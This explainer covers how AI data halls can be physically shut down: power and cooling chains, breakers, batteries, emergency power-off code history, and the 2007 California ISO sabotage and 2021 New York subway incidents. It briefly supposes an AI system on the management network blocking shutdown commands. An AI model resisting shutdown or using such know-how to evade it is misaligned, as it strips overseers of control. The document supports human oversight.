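# Emergency power-off and physical shutdown of AI data halls

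## How an AI data hall is powered and cooled, and where the power can be cut

An AI data hall is a room or section of a data centre that holds racks of computers with shared power and cooling. The computers train AI models or run them for users. A physical shutdown stops the computers by cutting their electricity or cooling. Operators normally stop computers with a command, so physical shutdown matters mainly when a command has failed or nobody can be sure that it worked.

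In an orderly shutdown, software saves its work and closes before the power goes off. For a training run, the saved work is a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can later resume. A hard cut removes power without that step, so the machines lose any unsaved work. The user guide to NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack (NVIDIA, 2025) gives administrators one command that lets the operating system close its processes before power-off and another that cuts power to the machine immediately.

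Both commands go over a network to a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each tray of the rack, which switches the machine off. The forced power-off stops the running job abruptly, but it still relies on software. It fails if the controller has crashed, the network is down or someone has changed the password. The power button on the machine is not much better, because according to the guide it leaves standby power on for as long as the machine is plugged in.

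That dependence is the main reason to want a way to cut power that bypasses software. An intruder could block the commands, and in principle so could an AI system that had gained access to the management network. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* recommends keeping that network physically isolated from users, which makes interference harder but doesn't remove the dependence on software. Fires and leaks are a more ordinary reason, because people need the power off before they work on equipment or spray water near it. No documented case has come to light of anyone shutting down a hall to stop an AI system, so the evidence on physical shutdown comes from fires, faults, accidents and sabotage.

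A physical switch can depend on software. Many large switches open on a remote signal, which may come from a building management system (BMS), the control system that monitors and operates a building's power and cooling equipment. NVIDIA's management software for these racks, Mission Control, exchanges information with such systems to coordinate responses to power and cooling events. A handle pulled by hand or a button wired directly to the switch does not depend on software.

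### A hypothetical hall

Real sites vary widely in size, so a hypothetical hall is a useful reference for comparing them. It has 64 racks, each with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation) and each drawing about 130 kilowatts (kW). Together, the racks hold 4,608 GPUs and draw about 8.3 megawatts (MW). They are modeled on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Supermicro lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for its version.

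Commercial designs exist for halls of about this size. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025) puts three clusters of 1,152 GPUs, 3,456 in all, into a single data hall. The hypothetical hall's 8.3 MW covers only the computing racks, and network and storage equipment would add to it. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, a manufacturer's plan for a 7 MW site, includes eight support racks of 14 kW each for every eight computing racks. At that ratio, the hypothetical hall would draw about 9.2 MW before cooling. NVIDIA asks planners to allow 1.2 MW for each group of eight computing racks, which comes to 9.6 MW.

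A 1-gigawatt (GW) campus could power about 120 such halls (1,000 MW ÷ 8.32 MW ≈ 120), with some 550,000 GPUs in total, if every watt reached a computing rack. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, assume that cooling and electrical losses raise a site's draw to 1.1 to 1.2 times what its computing equipment uses, so the campus would hold 100 to 109 halls. The hall's racks are also slightly older than the newest model. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 190 to 230 kW, according to the same review, so 64 of them would need 12 to 15 MW.

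### From the substation to the chip

Electricity arrives at a data centre at thousands of volts, and each stage on the way to the chip lowers the voltage. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a layout for large modern sites in which the utility delivers 13,800 volts and the processor runs on 0.8 to 1.2 volts. Most stages have at least one breaker, a switch that can interrupt a live circuit by hand, automatically or on a remote signal. Opening a breaker turns off only the equipment beyond it that has no other source of power.

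The outermost breaker is at the substation where the site joins the grid. Opening it cuts grid power to the whole site, including the cooling plant and offices. It does not disconnect the site's own generators and batteries, which connect further in.

The supply then reaches the medium-voltage switchgear, rows of cabinets whose breakers divide it among several transformers. Opening one of these breakers turns off one transformer and the equipment that depends on it alone, which is often very little. In Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 65*, a 2018 plan for a conventional data centre rather than an AI site, two separate medium-voltage switchboards supply each computer rack, so the racks can keep running when one switchboard loses power.

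The transformers lower the voltage to a level the building's equipment can use, typically 480 volts in the United States according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). In Vertiv's plan, an automatic transfer switch then selects between the utility and a generator and passes the current to a main switchboard. If someone opens a breaker on the utility side of the transfer switch, the generator starts and takes over, but opening the main breaker on the switchboard side disconnects both the utility and the generator.

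After the switchboard, the current enters the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics keep equipment running when the incoming supply fails. A UPS has an input breaker and an output breaker. Opening the input breaker makes the batteries take over, so the computers keep running. Opening the output breaker disconnects the computers from the grid, the generators and the batteries. Vertiv adds redundancy by arranging its UPS units in fours, any three of which can carry the load, so all four outputs have to open before the racks behind them lose power.

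The UPS feeds power distribution units (cabinets containing more breakers), which feed busways, the enclosed power rails that run above the rows of racks. Each rack draws current from the rails through tap-off boxes with their own breakers. Vertiv provides four distribution units and eight busways for every eight computing racks. At the same ratio, the hypothetical hall would have 32 distribution units and 64 busways.

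There are even more tap-off boxes. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes racks of this generation as having eight 60-ampere feeds, of which six are enough. To turn off one rack by hand, a person would have to open eight breakers, and opening the first two would not affect the computing. Turning off all 64 racks would mean opening 512 breakers. The current AC design for NVIDIA's newer racks has heavier feeds, four per rack, of which three are enough.

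NVIDIA's user guide makes the owner responsible for installing a main disconnect for the entire rack, within easy reach and clearly labelled as controlling the whole unit. The rack has eight separate feeds, so it has such a switch only if someone has designed one in. The equivalent for a whole room is the emergency power-off (EPO) button, which opens many breakers at once using shunt trips, coils that release a breaker when they receive an electrical signal.

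Inside the rack, power shelves convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. A metal bar carries it to the trays, where smaller converters produce the voltage for the chips. Administrators can switch the shelves off through the management network, but this again depends on software, and the alternative is to pull the plugs.

Cutting power to one rack will not necessarily end the job running on it. NVIDIA's Mission Control software saves checkpoints frequently, detects failed equipment, and automatically restarts the work on healthy machines. NVIDIA built this to protect customers from faults, but the software responds the same way when someone cuts power to a rack to stop a job. To stop a particular job with a partial cut, someone would have to cut power to every machine the job could move to, or disable automatic recovery first.

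Two newer designs change where the power can be cut. Huntington and Tu describe halls that convert the current to 800 volts DC before it reaches the racks, in some cases through a central unit of up to 2 MW at the end of a row. The main breaker of such a unit could turn off about 15 racks like those in the hypothetical hall at once. The boxes that feed individual racks also have breakers, and the row's distribution equipment includes shunt trips. ABB's *Next Generation Medium Voltage Architecture for AI Data Centers* proposes moving the UPS and its batteries up to medium voltage. The switchboards downstream of the transformers would then also be downstream of the batteries, so opening their breakers would stop the computers immediately instead of switching them to battery power, as in the older layout.

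### What keeps the computers running after a cut

Ride-through is the time equipment keeps working after it loses its normal power or cooling. For power, it ranges from a few hundredths of a second to days, depending on which energy stores remain connected to the chips.

The smallest energy store is in the power shelves. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore holds 4,680 joules, enough to run it for about 0.036 seconds at 130 kW. NVIDIA added the capacitors to even out rapid swings in demand, not as a backup. Some charge remains after computing stops, which is why the GB200 guide specifies a wait of three to five minutes between switching the shelves off and switching them on again.

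When a job ends abruptly, the GPUs in the same racks keep drawing power in a "burner" mode, then reduce it gradually to avoid a sudden drop in load on the grid. A high power-meter reading just after a stop command therefore does not prove that the job is still running. A hard power cut bypasses the burner mode, so the load disappears immediately.

Some racks also contain batteries. Huntington and Tu describe an optional set that delivers 80 kW for 60 seconds. The shelf in Delta's *Battery Backup System* delivers 33 kW for 90 seconds or 24 kW for 240 seconds, even after six years of ageing, so four of them could carry a 130 kW rack for 90 seconds. Open Rack Version 3, an industry standard for racks, specifies 15 kW for four minutes from each battery unit, according to Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1*. These batteries sit beyond every breaker in the room.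 Unless the action that opens the tap-off boxes also disconnects them, the rack keeps running until they run down.

The UPS usually stores enough energy to run a hall for several minutes. Schneider Electric's 2018 design specifies five minutes at full load, and this section assumes the same for the hypothetical hall. That requires 8.32 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 0.7 megawatt-hours (MWh). A 1 GW campus would need about 83 MWh. The batteries last longer if the computers are doing less. Mughees and colleagues put the power use of idle GPUs at 20 to 25 per cent of the full level. At that level, the same batteries would last very roughly 20 to 25 minutes.

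A simulation in the same review shows how little a loss of grid power affects the computers. It modelled a campus with 2 GW of computing equipment behind UPS units, then blocked current from the grid into those units. The campus's demand on the grid fell by about 1.98 GW, but the computers kept drawing about 1.95 GW from batteries. Real data centres in Virginia switched from grid to battery power in the same way in 2024 and 2026.

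Five minutes is enough because generators start a few seconds after the utility supply fails, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*. Diesel engines remain standard for long outages, as *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes, although Microsoft has run a data centre for 48 hours on a 1.5 MW hydrogen fuel cell. A site planned at Makarewa, New Zealand, would have up to 84 diesel engines for a demand of about 280 MW. A generator runs until its fuel is gone, and a tanker lorry can deliver more.

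At some AI sites, generators are becoming part of the everyday supply. Mughees and colleagues mention proposed AI facilities in Australia's Northern Territory that would rely on gas-fired generation. Since December 2025, Ireland has required new data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more to bring generation on site or nearby, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The hypothetical hall is about that size once its support racks and cooling are included. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, has planned a way to connect large users faster if they bring their own power plants. If a site can run entirely on its own gas turbines, opening the grid breaker will not stop it. Someone would have to shut down the turbines, close their fuel supply or open the breakers between them and the hall.

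For the hypothetical hall, with diesel generators and a conventional UPS, the position of the cut gives these times:

| Breakers opened | What they disconnect | How long the computers continue |
|---|---|---|
| Grid breaker at the substation | Grid supply to the site | As long as the generators have fuel |
| Main breakers beyond the transfer switches, on every path | Grid and generators | About five minutes at full load |
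| Every UPS output | Grid, generators and UPS batteries | A fraction of a second, or about one to four minutes if the racks have batteries |
| All eight tap-off boxes of one rack | The same sources, for that rack only | The same |

The faster ways to cut power in the table do more damage to work in progress. Cutting power at the main breakers leaves several minutes for cooperative software to write a checkpoint and close, but untrusted software gets the same time. Cutting power after the UPS gives neither any time.

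The power must also stay off. Administrators can set the machines in a GB200 rack to stay off when power returns, to resume their previous state, or to always switch on. With either of the last two settings, a hall that was running when the power failed will begin restarting as soon as someone closes the breaker.

### The cooling chain

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, and in these racks liquid carries most of that heat away. Lenovo gives 118 kW by liquid and 18 kW by air for its version of the GB300 rack. Coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks pressed against the chips, and back to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU's pumps keep the coolant moving, and its heat exchanger passes the heat to a second water circuit. That circuit carries the heat outdoors, either to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or to dry coolers, which blow outside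 air over the pipes. Fans and air-handling units remove the heat that the liquid doesn't. Backup power varies more for the cooling than for the computers. Vertiv gives the cooling loops their own UPS. Schneider Electric's 2018 design has no UPS for the cooling and relies on tanks holding five minutes' worth of chilled water until the generators have restarted the chillers. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100* feeds the chillers from separate transformers and generators, also without a UPS. Computers and cooling can therefore fail independently. If the chillers stop while the UPS keeps the racks at full power, 8.3 MW of heat keeps entering the coolant, and the chips slow down or switch themselves off when the pumps and remaining cold water can no longer keep them cool.

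## The 1959 Pentagon fire and the code rules behind the emergency power-off button

Some AI data halls have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, and others may not. In the United States, this depends largely on which wiring rules the designers followed. Engineers who have looked into these rules trace them to early mainframe computers and a 1959 fire at the Pentagon.

### The fire of 2 July 1959

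The fire broke out in an Air Force statistical agency's basement computer room at the Pentagon. According to Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005), a local history, the room had no sprinklers, and magnetic tape fuelled the blaze for more than five hours.

An officer quoted two days after the fire in N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Secrets Lost in Big Fire* said at least 7,000 reels of tape were lost, and thought that replacing the data would take five to ten years, if it could be replaced at all. The reels were acetate, which made things worse because acetate burns more readily than polyester, as the manufacturer 3M told its customers in the bulletin *Technical Talk* (1960).

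The government's own firefighters answered the first alarm at 10:45 a.m., but nobody called the Arlington County fire department until 11:16. Its chief complained that a guard then had his crews connect their hoses half a mile from the fire. James Fought, the county's battalion chief on duty, recalled that each crew's breathing apparatus lasted thirty minutes and that they needed ten to reach the fire and ten to get out, which left ten to fight it. About 300 firefighters took part, and more than 30 went to hospital. They put the fire out only after breaking through the concourse with jackhammers to release the heat.

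Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of four. The press reported $30 million within a day, while salvage crews were still clearing smoking debris. Arlington Fire Journal repeats that figure but also gives one of more than $7 million, which it attributes to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the private body that writes most US fire standards. Neither figure comes with a breakdown. The higher one looks like an early guess, so the lower one probably deserves more weight, though the two may count different things. The size of the burnt area is also uncertain. The local history gives 4,000 square feet, and the press report gives 20,000.

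Neither account lists live electrical equipment among the firefighters' problems. Reporters heard speculation that faulty wiring had started the fire. If it had, cutting the power in the first moments might have helped, but it would have done little once thousands of reels were burning. Sprinklers and an earlier call to the county would have been more useful than an emergency power-off button.

### NFPA 75, and two accounts of what the button was for

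NFPA responded to the Pentagon fire with a standard for computer rooms, now known as NFPA 75. Mark Aaby, who sits on the committee that maintains it, wrote in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Updates, changes to NFPA 75 affect data centers* that the fire was the main reason for the standard. NFPA's members adopted the standard tentatively in 1961 and officially in 1962.

One explanation for the power-off button requirement is that it protects firefighters, who don't want to spray water around live equipment. Another comes from Richard Schlosser, a data-centre designer who spent a week in a library searching old codes for the requirement's origin. He told TechTarget that it dated back to the Pentagon fire, after which Congress asked NFPA to write rules for data centres (*Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code*, 2010). Those rules included a kill switch.

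Donelan (2021) gave the other explanation in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers that credited the button to IBM. In this account, IBM published specifications for computer rooms in the 1950s and wanted to wire its mainframes in ways that the ordinary electrical rules did not allow, and the button was the condition for doing so. Insurers also wanted to protect mainframes from fire, because a mainframe could cost more than the building around it.

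Neither account is based on a published document from the time. Schlosser did archival research, but the article doesn't identify what the archive contained. Donelan's post cites no sources and amounts to one engineer's recollection.

There is better evidence for each purpose separately. The purpose clause of NFPA 75, as quoted by Aaby, is about protecting the equipment from fire, smoke, corrosion, heat and water, and does not mention firefighters. IBM had machines at stake in 1959. After the fire it told the Air Force to send "everything that belongs to us" to the government dump, which suggests that it still owned some of them. On the other side, Schlosser found in the 2000s that fire services regarded the button as a life-saving measure and were reluctant to give it up. The two accounts are compatible, since IBM could have introduced the button for its own reasons before the fire, and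 NFPA could have adopted it afterwards to protect the people who had to go in.

NFPA 75 does not automatically apply to every computer room. Owners are supposed to begin with a risk assessment, and local codes rarely require the standard, as Aaby noted in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Applying NFPA 75 in data centers*. Most federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, require it for their own facilities.

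That may change for AI halls. NFPA (2026) has published public proposals for the next edition. Lee Kaiser of the contractor ORR Protection Systems proposed applying the standard to any computer room that covers more than 1,000 square feet, uses at least 500 kW or contains a rack using at least 30 kW, partly because of the cost of AI equipment. The hypothetical hall, with 8.3 MW of computing in 130 kW racks, would have more than 16 times the threshold power for a room and more than four times that for a rack. Kaiser, who has installed fire protection in data centres for years, also said that nobody on any project had ever discussed the risk assessment.

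### Looser wiring in exchange for a way to cut the power

The button requirement comes mainly from a different NFPA document, the National Electrical Code, which US states and cities adopt as law. Article 645 of the code covers rooms for information technology equipment.

Many computer rooms move cool air through the space under a raised floor. If a cable burns there, the air spreads the smoke, so the code's ordinary rules restrict the wiring in such spaces and require installers to fasten it down. Article 645 relaxes those rules. The electrical engineer Matthew Danowski explains in EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* that it lets installers run a type of flexible conduit under the floor without securing it and allows simpler data wiring. Operators like this because it makes a room easier to rearrange.

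In return, section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones of it. A similar control must turn off the air conditioning that serves only that room and close the fire and smoke dampers, which are flaps in the air ducts. One control may do both. Danowski explains that looser wiring adds some fire risk, and a quick way to cut the power offsets it.

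Five other conditions apply. The room needs either its own air conditioning or dampers that close it off from a shared system. Its equipment must be "listed", meaning a recognised laboratory has tested that type of product for safety. Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings must separate the room from the rest of the building. Only the staff who run and maintain the equipment may have access, and the room may contain no unrelated electrical equipment.

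A designer can avoid Article 645's requirement for a button by following the ordinary wiring rules throughout. The article then does not apply, as the code official jar546 explained in *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*. The official admitted to having enforced the button for years without realising this. Engineers had argued about the requirement, but none had pointed out that their wiring complied with the ordinary rules.

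Donelan designed data centres with automatic sprinklers and no emergency power-off button, and wrote that several large technology companies had copied the approach. A licensed professional engineer usually has to approve such a design.

The ordinary rules may be easier to follow in AI halls than they were in older computer rooms. The racks in the hypothetical hall draw their power from overhead busways, and liquid removes most of their heat, so there is less reason to run loose cable through an underfloor air space. A hall built to the ordinary rules still has all the breakers described earlier, but it doesn't need a single control that opens them together.

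One limit on this way of avoiding the requirement concerns modular data centres, prefabricated enclosures that arrive with racks, power equipment and cooling inside. Article 646 of the code covers them, and the version in NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024) requires a means of disconnecting all their electronic equipment, whichever wiring rules the builder uses. A company that assembles AI capacity from such units would therefore have to provide that disconnect.

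State law can also require a disconnect. *Disconnecting Means*, a section of the workplace safety rules in the California Code of Regulations, requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in an information technology room, with the controls at the principal exit doors. The section does not limit this requirement to rooms that use looser wiring methods. As of September 2024, the only exception was for certain integrated electrical systems, so a California operator who has avoided the button under the electrical code may still need one under the workplace rules.

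### The campaign of 2007–2010 and the critical-operations exception

Until 2011 the electrical code required the controls to be at the principal exit doors. People pressed them by mistake, and occasionally on purpose. Ken Brill, founder of the Uptime Institute, an advisory body for data centres, called the resulting shutdown "a corporate heart attack".

In 2007 members of the institute and of AFCOM, an association of data-centre managers, began campaigning together to change the rule. Large companies had already tried to pressure NFPA and failed. The campaigners studied the button's history and travelled the country to talk to code panel members. According to TechTarget, Schlosser said that firefighters saw the proposal as a big step backwards for safety, so the campaigners offered them alternatives. A site could move the button into a locked room that firefighters could enter, or keep a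 trained supervisor on duty around the clock to shut it down for them. The last opportunity to object to the proposal passed in June 2010, and the change appeared in the 2011 edition.

Since then, owners have been able to agree on a different location for the controls with the authority having jurisdiction, the official or body that enforces the code at the site. Some can leave the controls out altogether. This second option is for "critical operations data systems", which the code defines as systems that have to run continuously for reasons of public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. They don't need remote disconnect controls if they meet five conditions:

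1. The site maintains an approved procedure for cutting the power and stopping the air movement in the room or zone.
2. Qualified staff are always available to advise emergency responders on how to disconnect it.
3. The room has smoke detection.
4. It has a suitable, approved fire-suppression system.
5. Cables under a raised floor meet specified standards.

"Business continuity" could describe almost any commercial data centre. Danowski notes that the definition can be read broadly and advises owners to get the authority to agree that their systems qualify. An AI company that sells access to its models around the clock would have a reasonable case, and a hall doing defence work could point to national security. Systems that qualify must meet some extra requirements, such as surge protection and breakers coordinated so that a fault trips only the nearest one.

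A site that uses the exception does not need the button, but it must still be able to cut the power. It relies on a written procedure and people who know it, rather than a device that anyone in the room can use. This suits a fire, where the staff and the firefighters want the same thing. It is less reassuring when someone outside the company wants the shutdown because they no longer trust the people running the hall.

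The exception also makes a button less likely in the most important halls, because operators that depend more on running without interruption have a stronger case for not having one.

### What the 2026 edition changed

The newest edition of the code came out in autumn 2025. While it was still a draft, the official who writes as jar546 warned colleagues not to assume that it had tightened the rules on the button. The six conditions had moved from section 645.4 to 645.5 with updated cross-references, and designers could still opt out.

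The NFPA panel's working draft of January 2024 supports this. It shows the same move and keeps the five conditions for critical operations. Most of the other changes are to wording, such as requiring controls to be "marked" instead of "identified". One substantive change extends the requirement for listed equipment to test and measurement devices, because quantum computers need them. The draft is not the final text, but the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2025) has no entry for Article 645 either.

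According to the Minnesota summary, a change elsewhere in the code now requires the owner to list, on a plaque or directory, the location of every power source that is not at the main service disconnect, the switch where the utility's supply enters. At a data centre with generators in several places, the list could greatly reduce the searching needed to turn off the whole building.

European countries base much of their national wiring rules on IEC 60364, the international standard for low-voltage installations. It calls for emergency switching wherever someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. Unlike the American Article 645, it doesn't relax cabling rules in exchange for a power-off button. Whether a particular computer room needs a button depends on the designer's judgement and local rules. Donelan refers to foreign equivalents of Article 645 but doesn't name any.

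### Automatic cuts when gas is released

A fire system can also cut the power automatically. Some computer rooms use gas instead of water to put out fires, because it leaves the equipment dry. The 2013 edition of NFPA 75 requires all electronic equipment in such a room to be disconnected when the system releases the gas, unless the risk assessment shows a need for continuous power. The gas can smother a flame, but a live electrical fault may keep producing heat and start the fire again once the gas thins out.

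In a hall that follows this rule, a false alarm that releases the gas also abruptly cuts power to the computers. The owner can avoid this by documenting why the computers have to stay on. Danowski gives the examples of facilities that serve hospitals and emergency services, where losing power could endanger the public.

Other rules can stop the cooling while the computers keep running. NFPA 90A, a ventilation standard, requires smoke detectors in larger air systems to shut off the fans. The International Mechanical Code, which many US jurisdictions adopt, has a similar rule but exempts systems that cannot spread smoke beyond the room. Danowski warns that if several air handlers share the same air space, one detector may have to stop them all, and the computers would probably go down too. In a liquid-cooled hall the effect would be smaller at first, since air removes only about an eighth of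 the heat from a rack like Lenovo's.

### How the circuit works

An EPO button cuts power to the racks by signaling other switches, so it does not carry the racks' current itself. In its revisions for the 2026 code, NFPA (2024) defines a remote disconnect control as a device and circuit that operates the disconnecting means "through a relay or equivalent device". A relay is a small switch that opens or closes when it receives an electrical signal, and it lets one press of the button signal many large switches at once.

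One possible sequence in the hypothetical hall begins when someone lifts a protective cover and presses the button, which completes a low-voltage control circuit. Relays then send current to the shunt trips, and internal springs force the breakers open. If the designers fitted the trips at the power distribution units, all 32 units would have to lose their supply. Other relay contacts shut down the UPS, stop the air handlers and close the dampers. The breakers normally stay open until someone resets them.

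Some rooms use contactors instead of shunt trips. A contactor is a heavy switch that a coil holds closed, and it opens when the coil loses power, so a broken control wire cuts power to the hall. A shunt trip needs current to work, so the same break disables the button, possibly without anyone noticing. Operators worried about accidental outages will tend to prefer shunt trips. If the main concern is that the button works when needed, contactors are safer, as are shunt trips with a monitor that reports a broken circuit.

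The circuit has to disconnect the UPS separately. If the button opened only the grid breaker, the batteries and then the generators would keep the racks running, as in any power failure. Firefighters who had been told that the grid supply was off could then be standing in a room full of live equipment.

Section 645.11 of the code requires a UPS inside the computer room to comply with the disconnection rule, and the control must also disconnect the battery from its load. The control must also cut power supplied by a UPS in another room, because section 645.10 requires it to cut power to all the electronic equipment, wherever the power comes from.

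Large UPS units usually have a pair of input terminals for the EPO circuit. A signal there makes the UPS turn off its inverter, the part that converts battery power to alternating current, and block the bypass through which grid current could otherwise reach the racks. The unit's control electronics generally process the signal, so this step can depend on software even when the button is hard-wired. Fitting a shunt trip to a breaker on the UPS output avoids that dependence, and it makes sense to use both the shunt trip and the EPO input.

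Batteries inside the racks are a newer complication. Section 645.11 exempts power sources of up to 750 volt-amperes, including batteries built into electronic equipment. The rack batteries described earlier supply 15 kW or more per unit, at least 20 times that limit. On a plain reading, a hall that relies on Article 645 would need a way to disconnect them as well. Some inspectors might not treat a shelf of batteries in a rack as a UPS, however, and batteries left connected would keep the computers running one to four minutes longer after someone presses the button.

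A large room may have several zones, each with its own power-off button. This limits the disruption from a small fire, but someone would have to press every button to stop a job that can restart elsewhere in the hall.

The code also permits additional safeguards against accidental operation. The simplest is a cover. A designer might also require two separate actions, or sound an alarm and delay the shutdown for several seconds so that staff can cancel it. Each safeguard makes a deliberate shutdown slightly slower or harder.

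Many systems also have a bypass key, which lets technicians test the button and relays without turning off the room. After an unwanted shutdown in 2003 at a data centre that Tom Roberts managed for the healthcare company Trinity, the local fire authority allowed him to leave the EPO system in bypass. But the building plans contained an error, and a loop in the wiring went around the bypass, so the button system shut the data centre down again in 2008. For an emergency shutdown, it is more worrying that someone might leave the key in bypass after a test, because pressing the button would then do nothing.

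Controlling equipment over a network creates a different weakness. Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers has proposed a cybersecurity chapter for the next edition of NFPA 75. It would require physical or logical separation between different types of system within a facility, and gives the example of separating electrical and cooling controls from customers' systems. In an AI hall, that would separate the models from the equipment that can turn them off. Another proposal, from a company promoting its own product, would have the standard mention safety systems that use AI to predict faults and disconnect the power automatically. Such systems might catch some fires sooner, but they would again give software control of the power switch.

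### How fast it works

Section 645.10 sets no maximum time for the power to go off, but typical component speeds allow a rough estimate. A control relay operates in about 10 to 20 milliseconds, and a shunt trip opens a large low-voltage breaker in roughly 50. The capacitors in the hypothetical hall's racks can then supply full power for another 36 milliseconds or so. Computing would therefore stop about a tenth of a second after the button is pressed, provided that there is no deliberate delay, the UPS output opens as quickly as the other breakers and the racks have no batteries.

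Nearly all of the real delay comes before the press, while someone decides to act and walks to the button.

Cutting the power takes much longer without a button. Suppose the approved procedure at the hypothetical hall is to open the main breaker on each of the 32 distribution units by hand. If one person needs 15 seconds per unit, including the walk between them, the job would take eight minutes. Some racks would keep running until near the end, because every rack has more feeds than it needs. Four people could split the units and finish in two minutes. Opening the UPS outputs instead might be even faster, depending on how many there are and how far apart they are.

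## Emergency buttons pressed by sabotage and by mistake: California in 2007 and New York in 2021

In April 2007 a technician in Folsom, California, pressed an EPO button to sabotage computers that were working properly. Anyone trying to stop an AI hall without its operators' help would have to do something similar. In New York in 2021 someone pressed an EPO button, apparently by mistake, and about half of the subway system stopped.

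### The California grid operator, 2007

The computers in Folsom belonged to the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), the non-profit that manages the state's electricity grid and runs its wholesale power markets. Lonnie Denison worked there as a system administrator for a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. *Guilty Plea in EPO Incident at Power Facility* (Miller, 2007) reports that the contractor had warned several days earlier that Denison should not have access to the site.

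On the night of Sunday 15 April, during a dispute with co-workers, Denison discovered that he had lost his computer privileges, but his door access still worked. Minutes later, at 11:23 p.m., he pressed the button, according to *Admin Faces Prison for Trying to Axe California Power Grid* (McMillan, 2007), which drew on an investigator's affidavit and a Justice Department statement. *FBI Arrests One in Power-Grid Sabotage* (Security Info Watch, 2007) reports that he used a hammer to break the glass plate covering the button.

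Most of the data centre lost power, and California ISO lost control of the computers it used to buy and sell electricity in real time. The energy management system, which helps run the grid itself, stayed on. California ISO (2007) said in a statement three days later that no customers lost electricity.

Matthew St. Amant, the police officer who investigated, wrote that California ISO could not communicate with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). California ISO said only that its markets were working by 3 a.m. and all the computers were back by 6 a.m. The 6 a.m. time is consistent with McMillan's report that 20 technicians took about seven hours to restore everything. The official cost of $14,000 equals $100 an hour for each of those technicians, so it probably covers little besides their time.

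The damage was small partly because electricity demand is low late on a Sunday. St. Amant thought a morning shutdown would have been "far more severe".

Denison told a friend that he had tried to "shut off the power grid", but he had hit the wrong computers. Hitting the right ones might not have been enough either, because California ISO had a second control centre. When he emailed a bomb threat the next day, California ISO evacuated about 500 people and moved grid operations there within minutes.

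Investigators identified Denison from surveillance video and his door code. He pleaded guilty that December to attempted damage of an energy facility. California ISO began reviewing its security policies. The lesson is that whoever revokes a person's passwords should revoke their door access at the same time.

### The New York subway, 2021

New York's Rail Control Center directs subway trains and communicates with their crews. On the evening of Sunday 29 August 2021, it lost contact with trains on eight lines. The state hired two engineering firms, HDR and WSP, to find out why. This timeline combines HDR's findings, as reported in Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*, with the time train service resumed.

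| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:25 p.m. | The utility's supply dips, and some mechanical equipment at the centre stops |
| 9:06 p.m. | Someone presses the EPO button on a power distribution unit, and everything connected to that unit loses power |
| 10:30 p.m. | Staff reset the unit's breakers |
| 11:15 p.m. | All systems at the centre are back to normal |
| 1:30 a.m. | Trains are running on every line |

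The firms concluded that the dip lasted only milliseconds and could not have caused the failure by itself, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button*.

The centre was back to normal 2 hours and 9 minutes after the button was pressed, but train service took another 2 hours and 15 minutes to recover. Five trains had stopped between stations with more than 550 people on board. Some passengers climbed out and walked along the tracks, so emergency crews had to search the tunnels before trains could run again. Governor Kathy Hochul said service could have resumed around midnight without that search, according to *Governor Hochul Directs Review of System Breakdown* (2021), a transcript released by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway.

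Finding the cause took much longer than restoring the power. The morning after the failure, Hochul blamed a power surge. Two days later, the MTA instead said that the backup generators had not taken over, an alert system had failed, and the batteries had run out at 9:14 p.m., according to Norwood News' *MTA Shares Preliminary Findings of Recent Subway Power Outage Investigation*. In findings dated 8 September, WSP named the button as the most likely cause. It relied on the electrical equipment's logs and the manufacturer's assessment of the equipment, according to the extract that Donelan posted. The button had no protective cover, and still had none when WSP investigated.

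Nobody publicly identified the person who pressed the button. Janno Lieber, the MTA's acting chief executive, said only that "it appears" to have been an accident, according to CBS News' *It Appears A Button Was Pushed Accidentally*. That is the most likely explanation, but the logs could show only that someone had pressed the button, not why.

The staff took 84 minutes to reset the breakers, which takes seconds once someone knows which ones to reset. WSP called the delay "not acceptable". HDR blamed how the centre had organised its maintenance and its lack of a proper power monitoring system. The MTA promised to install a building management system that would show the state of the equipment, and extra cables to give the centre more than one supply path. Hochul ordered a review of the MTA's other control centres.

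One button on one cabinet did so much harm because there was no second power path. Each rack in the hypothetical hall can lose two of its eight feeds and keep running, so if each rack takes two feeds from each of four distribution units, a press like the one in New York would not stop any computing.

### Trinity and the need for testing

Trinity, the healthcare company whose bypass failed because of faulty wiring, had emergency buttons throughout its data centre building. The first of its two unwanted shutdowns happened on Easter Sunday 2003, when the building was new and the company was starting to bring clinical applications online. Tom Roberts told TechTarget that the shutdown caused mass confusion.

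Until the second shutdown, in 2008, Roberts thought the bypass had disabled the buttons, but they still worked. A wiring error could just as easily disable a button that everyone believes works, and nobody would notice until an emergency.

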